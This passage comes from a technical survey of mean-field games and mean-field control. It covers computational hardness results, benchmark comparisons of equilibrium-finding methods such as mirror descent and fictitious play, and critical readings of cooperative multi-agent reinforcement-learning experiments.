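The first problem does not involve rewards. Its proof encodes a circuit in a population of agents. Each state represents one component of the circuit, and the share of agents in that state represents the component's output. Agents leave a common base state and return one step later. Their rates of leaving are set so that, for example, the share in one state equals the sum of the shares in two others. A distribution is stable only if the outputs of all the components are consistent with one another. Because the circuit may contain loops, a solver cannot simply compute the outputs in order.

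The proof for the linear case starts from a two-player game. Half of the population plays the row player and half the column player. In the first step each agent picks a strategy, and in the second it earns the average payoff of that strategy against the other half. An equilibrium of this population is an equilibrium of the two-player game, so an algorithm that quickly finds population equilibria would also quickly find equilibria of two-player games.

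These proofs show why the convergence theorems need monotonicity or a similar condition, since it is not enough for transitions to be independent of the population. They do not rule out fast algorithms for approximate solutions in large games. In the first two results the permitted error shrinks as the number of states grows, and in the third the difficulty may appear only at high precision. The proofs also require many states or actions, so with two zones and two actions a solver can still search a fine grid.

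Computing an equilibrium and collecting the data for it are also separate problems. Huang, He and Krause (2024) show that a learner with a list of candidate models, one of which is correct, can find an approximate equilibrium with about as much data as it would need for a few single-agent problems. The number of such problems is logarithmic in the number of candidates. They assume Lipschitz models but neither monotonicity nor contraction. Because the theoretical algorithm requires a lot of computation, they also offer a heuristic that requires less but lacks the guarantee.

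### The same instability under a planner

In the six-state game, every agent receives the highest possible reward when the population is evenly split and half of each side chooses A. The equilibrium is therefore also the team optimum in the mean-field limit, so the counterexample applies to mean-field control without changes. With a million agents over 100 steps, a planner that computes the equilibrium policy in advance earns about 27, while a team in which everyone chooses A earns nearly 50.

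In the six-state game, agents that predict the distribution instead of observing it, as in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024), start making mistakes after a few rounds. If the agents can observe the actual distribution, those on the larger side choose A and those on the smaller side choose B, and the team again earns almost the maximum.

Observation does not help if no action can affect the outcome. Consider the same rule $q(x)$ with one move per step, where every agent's reward is 1 minus the difference between the two sides' shares. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an infinite population that starts evenly split has a discounted return of 10. If the first random imbalance is one standard deviation, a team of a million agents gets 3.7 and a team of a trillion gets 5.6, whatever policy they use. The gap between the finite and infinite returns shrinks like $N^{-0.025}$.

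Motte and Pham's theorem for control without a condition on the discount factor guarantees an error of order $N^{-0.019}$ for these dynamics. The true rate is hardly better, so the bound cannot be improved much for populations that amplify their own imbalances.

Now suppose the planner can raise or lower each agent's probability of going left by up to 0.1. With a million agents, a typical imbalance of 0.0005 would grow to 0.004 in the next step, and the planner can cancel this with a push of 0.004. This keeps the imbalance from building up, and the team earns about 9.99. A timetable computed from the limit still earns 3.7, because an infinite population needs no pushes and so the timetable contains none. The planner can therefore control a population that amplifies imbalances if it measures the distribution at every step and can push strongly enough. With 50 agents, the first imbalance is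 typically 0.07, and it would grow by far more than a push of 0.1 can cancel.

### How hard the planner's problem is

The hardness of finding an equilibrium does not carry over directly to mean-field control, because a planner maximises one function and does not have to balance separate agents' incentives. In the two-player construction, $x$ and $y$ are the strategy shares in the two halves of the population, and $A$ and $B$ are the players' payoff tables. The average reward is a constant plus a multiple of $x^{\top}(A+B)\,y$, which is highest when each half uses a single strategy. The planner therefore only has to find the largest entry of $A+B$, even though finding an equilibrium of the same population is PPAD-complete.

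In other cases, an equilibrium is easy to find. Suppose each robot in a swarm picks one of many roles, some pairs of different roles complement each other, and a robot earns the share of the swarm whose role complements its own. Starting from any role, we can keep adding roles that complement all those already chosen until none is left. If the swarm spreads evenly over the resulting $k$ roles, each robot earns $1 - 1/k$. Any other role fails to complement at least one of them, so no robot gains by switching.

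The team optimum is harder to compute. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the highest possible average reward is $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest set of roles that all complement one another. Finding this set is the clique problem, which is NP-hard, so the planner's problem is NP-hard even with a single state, one step and linear rewards.

An approximate answer takes less computation. Replacing a distribution with a random sample of $k$ robots lowers the expected average reward by at most $1/k$, so a planner that accepts a loss of 0.1 can check every way of dividing ten robots among the roles. With 50 roles there are about 63 billion ways, which a computer can handle.

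Partial observation makes the planner's problem hard even when agents do not interact. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that it is NP-hard to find the best randomised action rule for a single agent that cannot see its state and must use the same rule everywhere. This is a special case of finding the best shared rule for a team whose agents cannot see their own states.

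A planner has an easier task if it only needs a policy that no small change can improve. When the average reward is $x^{\top}Ax$ for a symmetric table $A$, as in the robot example, Ghosh and Hollender's results for two players with a common payoff apply. The symmetric equilibria are exactly the points where gradient ascent on this reward stops. Finding one to moderate precision takes polynomial time, but at extremely high precision the problem is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD that researchers believe to be smaller. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) finds the same contrast in games with more players: computing an equilibrium in which interchangeable players act alike is PPAD-complete in general and CLS-complete when all players share one payoff. Gradient ascent can still stop at a poor policy, as when all drones keep the old radio link.

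Control can require more data than finding an equilibrium of the game, which reverses the earlier comparison. The team's reward might be high only near one particular distribution, and a planner that has to learn the rewards cannot know which one until it has steered the population there. With ten states and shares in multiples of 5 per cent, there are about 10 million distributions to search, and with twenty states there are about 69 billion. A learner looking for an equilibrium, as in the result of Huang and colleagues, can ignore most of them because it only has to check what one agent could gain while the population's distribution stays fixed.

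In all of these constructions, the difficulty comes from the number of states and actions, not the number of agents. When the number of states is fixed, a planner can still work with counts of the agents in each state. *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (2020) uses this kind of method to solve an example with 100 controllers that all observe the empirical distribution.

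## Simulation comparisons of the equilibrium methods

The hardness proofs concern worst cases, so they do not show how well fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and mirror descent perform on ordinary games. To compare these methods, researchers usually run each one for a fixed number of rounds on a game small enough that a program can compute an exact best response, then measure the exploitability of the final policy.

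Computing exploitability takes two passes through the game. A forward pass computes the distribution path that the policy produces, and a backward pass finds the best action against that path in every state at every step. On a 20 by 20 grid with five actions and 100 steps, the backward pass computes 200,000 values, which is quick. The computation needs the exact rewards and transition probabilities, even when the learning method does not. Exploitability is measured in the units of the game's reward, so scores from different games are not comparable.

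### An epidemic game

An epidemic game from Cui and Koeppl's 2021 paper on entropy regularisation became a standard test. Each agent is healthy or infected, and at each of 50 steps it either goes out or keeps its distance. An infected agent loses 1 per step and recovers with probability 0.3. An agent that keeps its distance loses 0.5 and avoids infection. A healthy agent that goes out becomes infected with probability 0.81 times the infected share of the population.

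Far from the last step, a healthy agent is indifferent between going out and keeping a distance when 37 per cent of the population is infected. Infection then lowers its reward by an extra 0.5 per step for 3.3 steps on average, or 1.67 in total, and a 30 per cent risk of losing 1.67 equals the 0.5 penalty for distancing. The best response is to keep a distance if everyone goes out, because the infected share rises to 63 per cent, and to go out if everyone keeps a distance, because the disease dies out. Fixed-point iteration therefore keeps overshooting. At equilibrium, about 59 per cent of the healthy agents go out at a typical step, which a rule that gives them all the same best action cannot produce.

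Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, ran neural-network versions of five methods on this game. Exploitability fell steadily under fictitious play and mirror descent, but not under fixed-point iteration, policy iteration (which always switches to the action that looks best against the latest population) or the softmax iteration of Cui and Koeppl. The infected share also changed smoothly under mirror descent but oscillated in Cui and Koeppl's solution. Infection in this game depends on the population, so the convergence theorems for fictitious play and mirror descent do not apply.

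### Games with billions of states

Perolat and colleagues tested mirror descent with exact tables on much larger games. In one, a crowd leaves a 20-storey building with 800,000 floor cells over 10,000 steps, which makes 8 billion combinations of cell and step. In the largest, a crowd on a grid of a million cells follows a target that moves towards a random corner every 200 steps, five times in all. The target's moves have 1,365 partial histories, and the policy needs an entry for every cell at each of the 200 steps following each history, for a total of 273 billion states.

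Mirror descent needed 5 terabytes of memory for the full moving-target game. Fictitious play would have needed 10, because it stores both an average policy and the latest best response, so Perolat and colleagues compared the two methods only on a smaller version. Mirror descent reduced exploitability faster on that version, in the building game, in games where several populations chase one another, and on randomly generated games with up to 20,000 states.

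The step size had to be chosen carefully. In the random games, a step of 0.1 was reliably fast, but a step of 1 was sometimes unstable. The plotted runs used 0.0001 for the building and 0.00001 for the chase.

A setting printed in the caption casts doubt on the building comparison. In round $t$, fictitious play moves its average policy a fraction $\alpha/(2+t)$ of the way to the newest best response. The caption gives $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, which would move the average by less than 0.01 per cent in 10,000 rounds. Unless that value is a misprint, the average policy of fictitious play, the losing method, barely changed during the simulation.

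Most of these games include the reward term $-\log\mu(x)$, which pays agents for standing where few others are. With this term the equilibrium and the team optimum coincide. An agent that joins cell $x$ lowers the reward of everyone there, and its marginal effect on the others is

$$\mu(x) \times \Big(-\frac{1}{\mu(x)}\Big) = -1$$

in every cell, so correcting for it changes nobody's choice. The population's average of $-\log\mu$ is the entropy of its distribution, which is concave. If nothing else in the game depends on the population, the equilibrium is therefore the team optimum, and exploitability is an upper bound on the team's loss. Results on such games carry over directly to cooperative teams. They give no information about tasks like the two-route problem, where equilibrium and optimum differ.

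### Neural networks instead of tables

Averaging neural networks for fictitious play is as hard as summing them for mirror descent. For fictitious play, Laurière and colleagues train a single network to learn the average policy by imitating a stored sample of actions from past best responses. The sample grows with every round. Their mirror descent method uses the same identity as the population-aware method.

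| Game | Size | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2 states | 50 |
| Gathering on a line (linear-quadratic) | 100 positions | 10 |
| Spreading out over four rooms | 10 × 10 cells | 40 |
| Maze with congestion | 20 × 20 cells | 100 |
| Three populations chasing one another | 5 × 5 cells | 10 |

Mirror descent reached the lowest exploitability in all five games. The games are all small enough to solve with a table, so the experiments show that learning from samples can come close to the exact solution, but they don't show that it can solve games too large for tables. The published curves are the best from a sweep over settings.

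During training, the probability of a bad action shrinks towards zero, so its logarithm falls without limit and causes numerical errors. Laurière and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. This is equivalent to entropy regularisation with weight $(1-\alpha)\tau$, so the practical version brings back some of the bias that mirror descent avoids in theory.

The proofs also don't cover the gathering game, but for a different reason: it is not monotone. An agent at position $x$ receives a reward of $-\frac{\kappa}{2}(m-x)^2$, so it earns more when it stays close to the population's average position $m$. For two populations with averages $m$ and $m'$, the sum in the monotonicity condition is $\kappa(m-m')^2$, which is positive whenever the averages differ. Exact mirror descent still reached an exploitability of $10^{-12}$.

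### Starting from unfamiliar distributions

In these experiments the population always starts from the same distribution. Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained one policy on several starting distributions and tested it after 200 rounds. In the table, "blind" policies receive only the agent's state and the time, and the others also receive the population distribution. The two blind versions of mirror descent are the 2022 method and the new method without the distribution as an input.

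| Game | Blind fictitious play | Blind mirror descent (2022) | Blind mirror descent (new) | Fictitious play that sees the distribution | Mirror descent that sees the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out, one room | 135.32 | 175.91 | 163.42 | 84.76 | 78.2 |
| Spreading out, four rooms | 146.45 | 166.84 | 159.67 | 72.66 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.24 | 80.81 | 61.71 | 40.12 | 22.05 |
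| Gathering on a line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.78 | 8.20 |

Seeing the distribution helps in the first three games, where the last two columns differ by 8, 17 and 45 per cent. Exploitability is still large, and no method came close to equilibrium in the single room of 121 cells. An agent there earns $\ln 121 = 4.8$ per step in a perfectly even crowd, so an exploitability of 78.2 equals about 16 steps of that reward.

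The gathering game reverses the order. Wu and colleagues explain that the penalty for moving is small relative to the reward for staying together, so a blind policy can send everyone to the same fixed spot from any start. No agent gains by going elsewhere, so exploitability is zero. A planner would reduce travel by choosing a meeting point near where the agents already are, but exploitability does not measure this difference.

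The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues adds common noise and prints the same table digit for digit, so the two papers provide one set of numbers. Its tests with shocks are narrow because the policy only had to tell two sequences of shocks apart in each game. The beach bar either closes or stays open halfway through the episode, and the gathering game uses two fixed sequences of pushes.

### Random games with a different winner

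*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on games with stationary equilibria, and its results contradict the earlier comparisons, which suggested that mirror descent is the best general method. The suite contains hand-made games, sorted by mathematical structure, and random games in which the population affects both rewards and transitions through random coefficients. These effects are either added to the base values or multiply them.

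The table gives the average exploitability over ten random games of each type, plus or minus the standard deviation. Particle swarm is a new method that searches for the lowest exploitability by moving 200 candidate policies.

| Method | 5 states; transitions added, rewards multiplied | 5 states; both multiplied | 25 states; both added | 25 states; transitions multiplied, rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
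| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

The standard deviations help distinguish a method that fails on one game from a method that fails on all of them. When both effects multiply, the standard deviation for fixed-point iteration is three times the mean. Ten non-negative scores give that ratio when nine are practically zero and one is not, so the method solved nine games and failed on one, with an exploitability of about 0.73. For mirror descent on the larger games, the standard deviation is less than a third of the mean. This is impossible if any of the ten scores is zero, so the method missed the equilibrium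 in every game.

Fixed-point iteration always returns one best action per state. Its near-zero scores mean that these random games have equilibria, or near-equilibria, in which agents do not need to randomise. This is probably because random effects from 25 states partly cancel, so the best action stays the same for most distributions. Mirror descent needs many rounds before its softmax puts nearly all the probability on one action. The random games of Perolat and colleagues include the term $-\log\mu(x)$, which forces agents to spread out and favours a method that randomises. Cooperative tasks with congestion, such as the two-zone fleet, resemble those games more than the random games of Magnino and colleagues.

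With 400 states, multiplicative transitions and additive rewards, fixed-point iteration and fictitious play still had average exploitabilities below 0.001, while the particle swarm's was about 5.3. Magnino and colleagues recommend always running plain fixed-point iteration first, because if it succeeds, a more elaborate method is unnecessary.

The hand-made games also produced results that no theorem predicts. Fictitious play converged in games without monotonicity. Mirror descent often did well on these games, including a rock-paper-scissors game whose rewards are not strictly monotone, but it needed careful tuning. In a game with two beach bars and a reward for joining the crowd, mirror descent and the particle swarm reached different equilibria. In another game, a move into a cell fails more often as the cell fills up, and always fails once the cell holds 18 per cent of the population.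 One solver found an equilibrium in which every agent stands still, although agents are rewarded for reaching a target cell.

### Libraries and speed

Software libraries now handle much of the routine work in these comparisons. OpenSpiel, a general library for games, includes the 2022 neural mirror descent method. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) released *MFGLib*, a Python library in which users define their own games and automatic tuners choose each algorithm's settings. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026) released MFAX in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*. MFAX also supports common noise, partial observation and several starting distributions. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues timed one update of the population distribution in the gathering game, with 100 states and seven actions.

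| Library | Seconds per update |
|---|---|
| MFAX, exact update | 0.0003 |
| OpenSpiel | 0.0054 |
| MFGLib | 0.358 |

A run of 200 rounds with 30 steps each needs 6,000 updates, which would take about 2 seconds in MFAX and 36 minutes in MFGLib.

Wibault and colleagues also compared methods by running time rather than by rounds, which is fairer because a round can take much longer in one method than in another. In their games, agents see a shared signal, such as prices, but not the full distribution. Their method feeds past signals to a network with memory. It samples only the common shocks and computes the average over each agent's possible moves exactly. It converged about ten times faster than methods that sample everything. In a beach bar game, its agents learned to leave just before the bar might close.

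Neural mirror descent did poorly in that game because its policies had no memory. It also lagged in an economic model where memory mattered little, possibly because it does not use the fact that the actions, which are shares of wealth to spend, have a natural order. The new method has no convergence proof but converged stably in every experiment. The experiments measure exploitability by comparing each policy with a deviator that sees everything, so even an exact equilibrium among agents with limited information can score above zero.

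### What a low score leaves out

All these scores are for an infinite population. In the single room of 121 cells, an infinite population spread evenly earns 4.80 per agent and step, with zero exploitability. When 50 agents follow the same policy independently, some share a cell by chance and the average reward is 3.65. If each agent had its own cell, the average would be $\ln 50 = 3.91$. The infinite-population limit therefore overstates the reward by 1.14 per step, and its zero exploitability does not reflect the 0.26 that the 50 agents lose by not coordinating.

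The tuning also relies on information that a practitioner may lack. For the main comparisons, Magnino and colleagues chose each method's best settings by its final exploitability over four runs, and Wu and colleagues also used the best settings they found. A company that learns from its own vehicles has no exact model, so it cannot compute exploitability to choose a step size. The rankings show how each method performs with well-chosen settings, which probably helps mirror descent most because it is very sensitive to them.

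The hand-made games are mostly lines or grids of cells, and in most of them the population affects rewards but not movement. Exceptions such as the epidemic game are small. The building game has 8 billion states, but it has only seven actions per agent and simple rules of motion, so its size is little evidence that the methods would work for vehicles that slow one another down or robots with noisy sensors.

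## Cooperative tasks in simulation and on real systems

A cooperative team can be scored by its average reward, which is a simpler measure than exploitability. Researchers typically train a policy on the infinite-population limit or on a simulated team, run it with different numbers $N$ of simulated agents, and compare its reward with the reward from ordinary multi-agent methods on the same task.

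Mean-field methods are usually compared with two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent learns from its own observations, usually with one network shared by all agents. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a critic that sees information about the whole team during training. The team optimum is unknown in most of these tasks, so a comparison shows which policy earned more reward but not how far either was from the optimum.

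Broad comparisons of this kind are recent. Cui and colleagues note that earlier studies of mean-field control tested their algorithms on only one or two examples.

### Senders on a shared link

Gu and colleagues tested MFC-K-Q, their kernel Q-learning method, on a communication link that $N$ senders share. Each sender has a queue of packets and chooses how many to send in each round. The link can carry 0.4 packets per sender. If the average sending rate $F$ exceeds this, each sender's packets fail to arrive with probability $(F-0.4)/F$ and go back into its queue. A sender that empties its queue receives a new one of random length. The reward is 30 times the throughput, minus 10 times the squared latency, minus 50 times the loss.

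The planner learned from a simulator of the infinite-population limit, which it sampled once for every pair of a distribution and a rule on a grid with steps of 0.1. Gu and colleagues then ran the policy with 5 to 100 senders, from 500 random starting points. They compared it with three rivals:

- MFQ, which also learns a mean-field Q-function but rounds to the nearest grid point
- Deep PPQ, a deep reinforcement learning method for congestion control
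- PCC-VIVACE, a decentralised congestion-control protocol

Deep PPQ performed best with fewer than 35 senders but got worse as the number grew. MFC-K-Q outperformed all three other algorithms with more than 40 senders, although the paper's abstract gives the threshold as 50.

The policy computed for the mean-field limit does badly in small teams because the senders randomise independently. Suppose every sender has one packet and sends it with probability 0.4, which in the limit exactly fills the link, so that every packet sent arrives. With 10 senders, the link drops 15 per cent of the traffic on average, falling to 8 per cent with 40 senders and 5 per cent with 100. The limit model omits these losses, so planning with it alone gives no reason to leave a safety margin.

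The method worked in this test even though the $1/\sqrt{N}$ theorem by Gu and colleagues does not cover it. Just above capacity, the loss probability rises 2.5 times as fast as the average sending rate, which makes the Lipschitz constant $L_P$ at least 1.25. The theorem requires $\gamma(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi) < 1$, but here the left-hand side is at least 1.75, even with the test's low discount factor of 0.5. This discount factor also makes the task easier, because a reward ten rounds ahead counts for only about a thousandth of an immediate one.

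Part of MFC-K-Q's lead over MFQ comes from how it estimates values between grid points. With 65 or more senders, it earned an average reward of 1.4 with its best kernel, 1.2 when it averaged the three nearest grid points, and 1.07, about the same as MFQ, when it used only the nearest one. The other two baselines are specialised congestion controllers. Gu and colleagues did not test a general cooperative method such as MAPPO on this link.

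### Many small agents and one large one

Cui and colleagues compared their major-minor method, M3FPPO, with IPPO and MAPPO on five tasks. M3FPPO applies PPO to the distribution-level problem with a major agent.

In the first task, the minor agents must match a pattern of two clusters that grow and shrink in turn. In Formation, they spread out around a major agent that follows a moving target. In Beach, they stay near a moving bar while avoiding crowds. In Foraging, small vehicles such as drones collect packages and unload them at a slow truck. In Potential, the minor agents push a large object towards a target by repelling it.

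The table gives the average total reward per episode with 20 minor agents. Higher is better, so negative values should be close to zero.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | M3FPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | −43.9 | −26.0 | −22.2 |
| Formation | −51.1 | −101.1 | −63.9 |
| Beach | −350.3 | −342.9 | −303.5 |
| Foraging | 735.3 | 803.9 | 1,479.4 |
| Potential | −27.1 | −26.7 | −31.3 |

M3FPPO performed best on three of the five tasks, and in Foraging its reward was 84 per cent higher than MAPPO's. In Formation, however, its loss was 25 per cent larger than IPPO's, and in Potential it was 17 per cent larger than MAPPO's. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. Cui and colleagues nonetheless write that M3FPPO "matches or outperforms" both methods.

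M3FPPO's advantage probably comes from how it assigns credit. When 20 agents share an average reward, one agent's action barely changes that average, so IPPO gets little information about which actions are good. M3FPPO evaluates a rule that all the agents follow, which has a large effect on the average. But it has less control over individual agents. It divides the area into 49 cells (seven in Potential), and all the minor agents in a cell use the same action probabilities, or the same average direction and spread. This may explain the losses in Formation and Potential.

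The baselines were weaker than they could have been. IPPO and MAPPO ran with M3FPPO's settings, including a batch of 24,000 steps per update, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that such large batches can make them unstable. In Formation, MAPPO lost twice as much as IPPO although its critic receives more information, which suggests that training went wrong. The table compares the best policy from each method, so its confidence intervals measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

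The published description of Beach does not match its reported results. In that description, each agent loses 2.5 per cell of distance from the bar, and the team loses 6.25 times the sum of the squared shares of agents in each cell. The lowest possible loss is 3.05 per step, reached around a stationary bar with 36 per cent of the agents at the bar and 16 per cent in each neighbouring cell. Over an episode of 200 steps that adds up to 610, twice the loss reported for M3FPPO. Discounting at 0.99 would lower the minimum to 264 and could explain the total, but not why the trained agents put up to 70 per cent of the population at the bar. The experiments therefore probably used different weights from the printed ones, which affects the interpretation of the scores but not the ranking of the methods.

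### Swarms with limited sight

For agents that see only part of the population, Cui and colleagues used tasks from physics and swarm robotics. In Aggregation, agents observe their own position with noise and have to gather. In the Vicsek model, agents move across a surface and have to align their headings, and each agent sees only the headings of nearby agents relative to its own. The Kuramoto model is the same task without movement. The measure of alignment is

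$$R = \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{i\theta_j}\Big|$$

where $\theta_j$ is agent $j$'s heading. It is 1 when all the agents face the same way. With 200 random headings it averages about 0.06.

With 200 agents, the mean-field method reached an $R$ above 0.9 on every surface in the Vicsek task and close to 0.99 on a torus, a flat square whose opposite edges join. The ordinary methods IPPO and MAPPO usually did about as well. Cui and colleagues also trained a swarm to misalign, which brought $R$ down to the order of 0.01. This is less impressive than the alignment result, since agents that choose headings at random come close to that value without learning.

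On the harder Kuramoto task, Cui and colleagues report unstable training and poorer alignment, and suggest that movement helps agents to align over time. A moving agent meets many others, so its surroundings come to resemble the whole population, whereas agents that stay put always see the same neighbours and can agree locally on a heading that differs from the rest of the swarm's.

The mean-field method took much less computing time per training step. The table gives this time in seconds for Aggregation with 50 agents in two to five dimensions. The kernel version represents the agents' rule with a few points on each axis, and the histogram version divides the whole space into cells.

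| Method | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, kernel | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Mean-field, histogram | 5.7 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 76.3 |
| IPPO | 146.6 | 147.0 | 147.3 | 146.9 |

IPPO was 26 times slower in two dimensions, but it collected 50 samples from each simulated step, one per agent. The mean-field planner collected only one because it makes one decision for all agents. The table therefore does not show which method reaches a given reward sooner. The histogram version slows down because five cells per dimension make 3,125 cells in five dimensions. It still did better than the kernel version in two and three dimensions, where many cells give finer control, but it stopped learning in the highest dimensions.

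Two further tests showed that seeing the population distribution helped during training but that agents could do without it afterwards. In the Vicsek task, a single fixed rule, the one the trained planner chose at the first step, was enough to align 200 agents when they used it at every step. But when Cui and colleagues trained PPO without showing it the population distribution, it failed to find any useful rule, even though one existed. The fixed rule did less well when the swarm started in a much tighter cluster than in training. The agents were already fairly well aligned, but they lost their alignment before regaining it.

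### Team against team

Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, studied two competing teams whose agents cooperate within each team. Their method, MF-MAPPO, gives each team one shared policy and one critic. The critic's only input is the two teams' distributions, so the input's size does not grow with the number of agents.

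The first test of MF-MAPPO was a rock-paper-scissors game with a known solution, played by two teams, Blue and Red. Each agent holds one of the three positions, and at each step it either stays or moves to the next one. Blue starts entirely at rock and Red entirely at paper, and the value of the game for Blue is $-1/3$. MF-MAPPO's average reward was −0.331, and three other PPO variants also came close to the value, with −0.340, −0.313 and −0.342. MF-MAPPO took 17 per cent less training time than the fastest of these variants. DDPG-MFTG, an earlier method for this kind of team game, trained for 61 hours without converging.

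Two flawed policies can also produce an average of $-1/3$ by chance, so the distributions are better evidence than the average that both policies are optimal. MF-MAPPO's teams spread evenly over the three positions, as the solution requires.

In the battlefield game, 100 Blue agents try to reach target cells and 100 Red agents try to stop them. An agent risks deactivation when the other team outnumbers its own in its cell. Each entry in the table is Blue's score, averaged over ten random seeds.

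| Red's policy | Blue: MF-IPPO | Blue: MAPPO-PS | Blue: MAPPO-CC | Blue: MF-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-IPPO | 61.54 | 73.85 | 70.60 | 86.26 |
| MAPPO-PS | 55.82 | 72.78 | 71.64 | 86.22 |
| MAPPO-CC | 51.60 | 68.81 | 65.58 | 82.58 |
| MF-MAPPO | 36.10 | 54.43 | 62.00 | 76.26 |

MF-MAPPO was the best attacker and the best defender against every opponent. DDPG-MFTG scored zero as Blue, and Jeloka and colleagues could not stabilise it. In a second game, Red plays a virus and Blue plays the population it infects. MF-MAPPO also did best in this game, except that MAPPO-CC's virus did more damage than MF-MAPPO's to the weak DDPG-MFTG population.

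Jeloka and colleagues built the three PPO variants used as baselines themselves, and each variant's critic also receives at least one team's distribution. The comparison therefore shows that a critic learns better when it sees only the distributions than when it also sees individual agents, but not how much the distribution itself contributes. They left out QMIX and MADDPG because those methods need the joint states and actions of all 200 agents. Head-to-head scores also do not measure how each policy would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

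On a larger 8 by 8 map, they ran only MF-MAPPO because the other methods needed too much computation, and they describe its behaviour without reporting scores. The Blue team feinted towards one target before turning to another, and the Red team split up to defend two corridors. All the agents in a team used the same policy, so they took on different roles because of their different positions and random draws.

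A real team rarely knows where all its opponents are, so Jeloka and colleagues also let the agents estimate Red's or Blue's distribution by exchanging messages with their neighbours. They report that the loss in reward falls as the number of message rounds rises from 5 to 12. The average loss was 4.56 for 3 rounds, 4.97 for 5, 4.69 for 10 and 4.53 for 12. All four confidence intervals overlap, so the data do not show that more communication reduced the average loss, although more rounds did make the loss vary less between runs.

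The method trains on a team of one size and then runs on larger ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy trained with 1,000 agents also worked for larger populations, with less random variation. According to a theorem in the paper, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum stays within $\epsilon$ for larger teams in the same proportion. This cannot hold exactly. Suppose each Blue agent can choose a safe cell or a gamble that puts it in cell X or Y with equal probability. The team earns 0.01 times the share of agents in the safe cell plus the squared difference between the shares in X and Y. If all $N$ agents gamble, the expected reward is $1/N$. Gambling is best for 50 agents, who expect to earn 0.02 instead of 0.01, but 5,000 agents would expect to earn 0.0002. The guarantee needs an extra error term that depends on the size of the smaller team.

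### Samples and sparse networks

Anand and colleagues tested SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, which learns on a sample of $k$ agents, on two small tasks. In one, eight local agents and a global agent move on a 6 by 6 grid, and the reward depends on the local agents' positions relative to the global agent. The reward rose steadily with $k$, and for $k$ below 8 it was only slightly lower than for the full team. A complete table for $k=8$ would have about $8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, far too many to fit in their machine's 12 gigabytes of memory, so the runs must have used a smaller representation than the algorithm's description suggests.

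The other task is a model of traffic controllers, with up to 50 local agents. Its reward also rose with $k$, but the task as printed requires no coordination. A local agent's action $a$ does not affect anyone's next state and appears only in the agent's own reward, in the term $-\max(s,a)$, where $s$ is the agent's state. Action 0 is therefore optimal whatever the others do, and the global agent has only one action. Any gain from a larger $k$ must come from something other than better coordination, such as less noise in the estimated values.

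Anand and colleagues compare the method only with itself at $k=n$, which is ordinary mean-field value iteration. They report that it beats this benchmark on both reward and computing time. But the reward rises steadily up to $k=n$, so a smaller $k$ cannot give a higher reward, and only the saving in time is plausible.

For sparse networks, Schmidt and Cui trained a graph neural network, which computes each agent's input from its neighbours' states. They tested it on two epidemic tasks against LWMFMARL, a method that uses population statistics and each agent's number of links. On a two-dimensional grid, agents decide whether to vaccinate. When the penalty for infection is very high, a controller that uses only overall statistics vaccinates everyone. The graph network vaccinated selectively, based on nearby infections, and had a lower loss.

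The other task is based on the earlier example of 20 triangles, where the five infected people are either concentrated or scattered. Agents receive a penalty if more than a fixed number of triangles contain several infected people. They should do nothing in the concentrated case and contain the infection locally in the scattered one. The graph network learned to tell the two cases apart, while LWMFMARL had to treat them the same way.

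Both tasks put LWMFMARL at a disadvantage. Every agent in a triangle has two links, and every agent on a grid has four unless it is at the edge, so the number of links carries almost no information. Schmidt and Cui themselves describe LWMFMARL as very effective in many settings with millions of nodes. The triangles were designed to show that the missing information can matter, and the tests do show this, but they don't show that it matters in typical networks. The tests did not include IPPO or MAPPO.

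### The measured error and the predicted rate

Cui and colleagues tested trained policies with different numbers of agents in both of their studies. In the major-minor study, they compared the reward with 2 to 50 minor agents to that of a system of 500. In the swarm study, they transferred policies from 200 agents to other team sizes. In both, the reward approached its large-team value as $N$ grew, as the theory predicts.

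These curves show that the error shrinks, but they are a weak test of the rate. Between 10 and 50 agents, an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and an error of order $1/N$ by a factor of 5. Random variation between episodes and imperfect training can make the two rates hard to distinguish.

The reward function gives a clearer indication of which rate to expect. In Beach, the crowding penalty is the sum of squared shares. If $N$ agents position themselves independently according to a distribution $\mu$, its expected value is

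$$\sum_x \mu(x)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 - \sum_x \mu(x)^2\Big)$$

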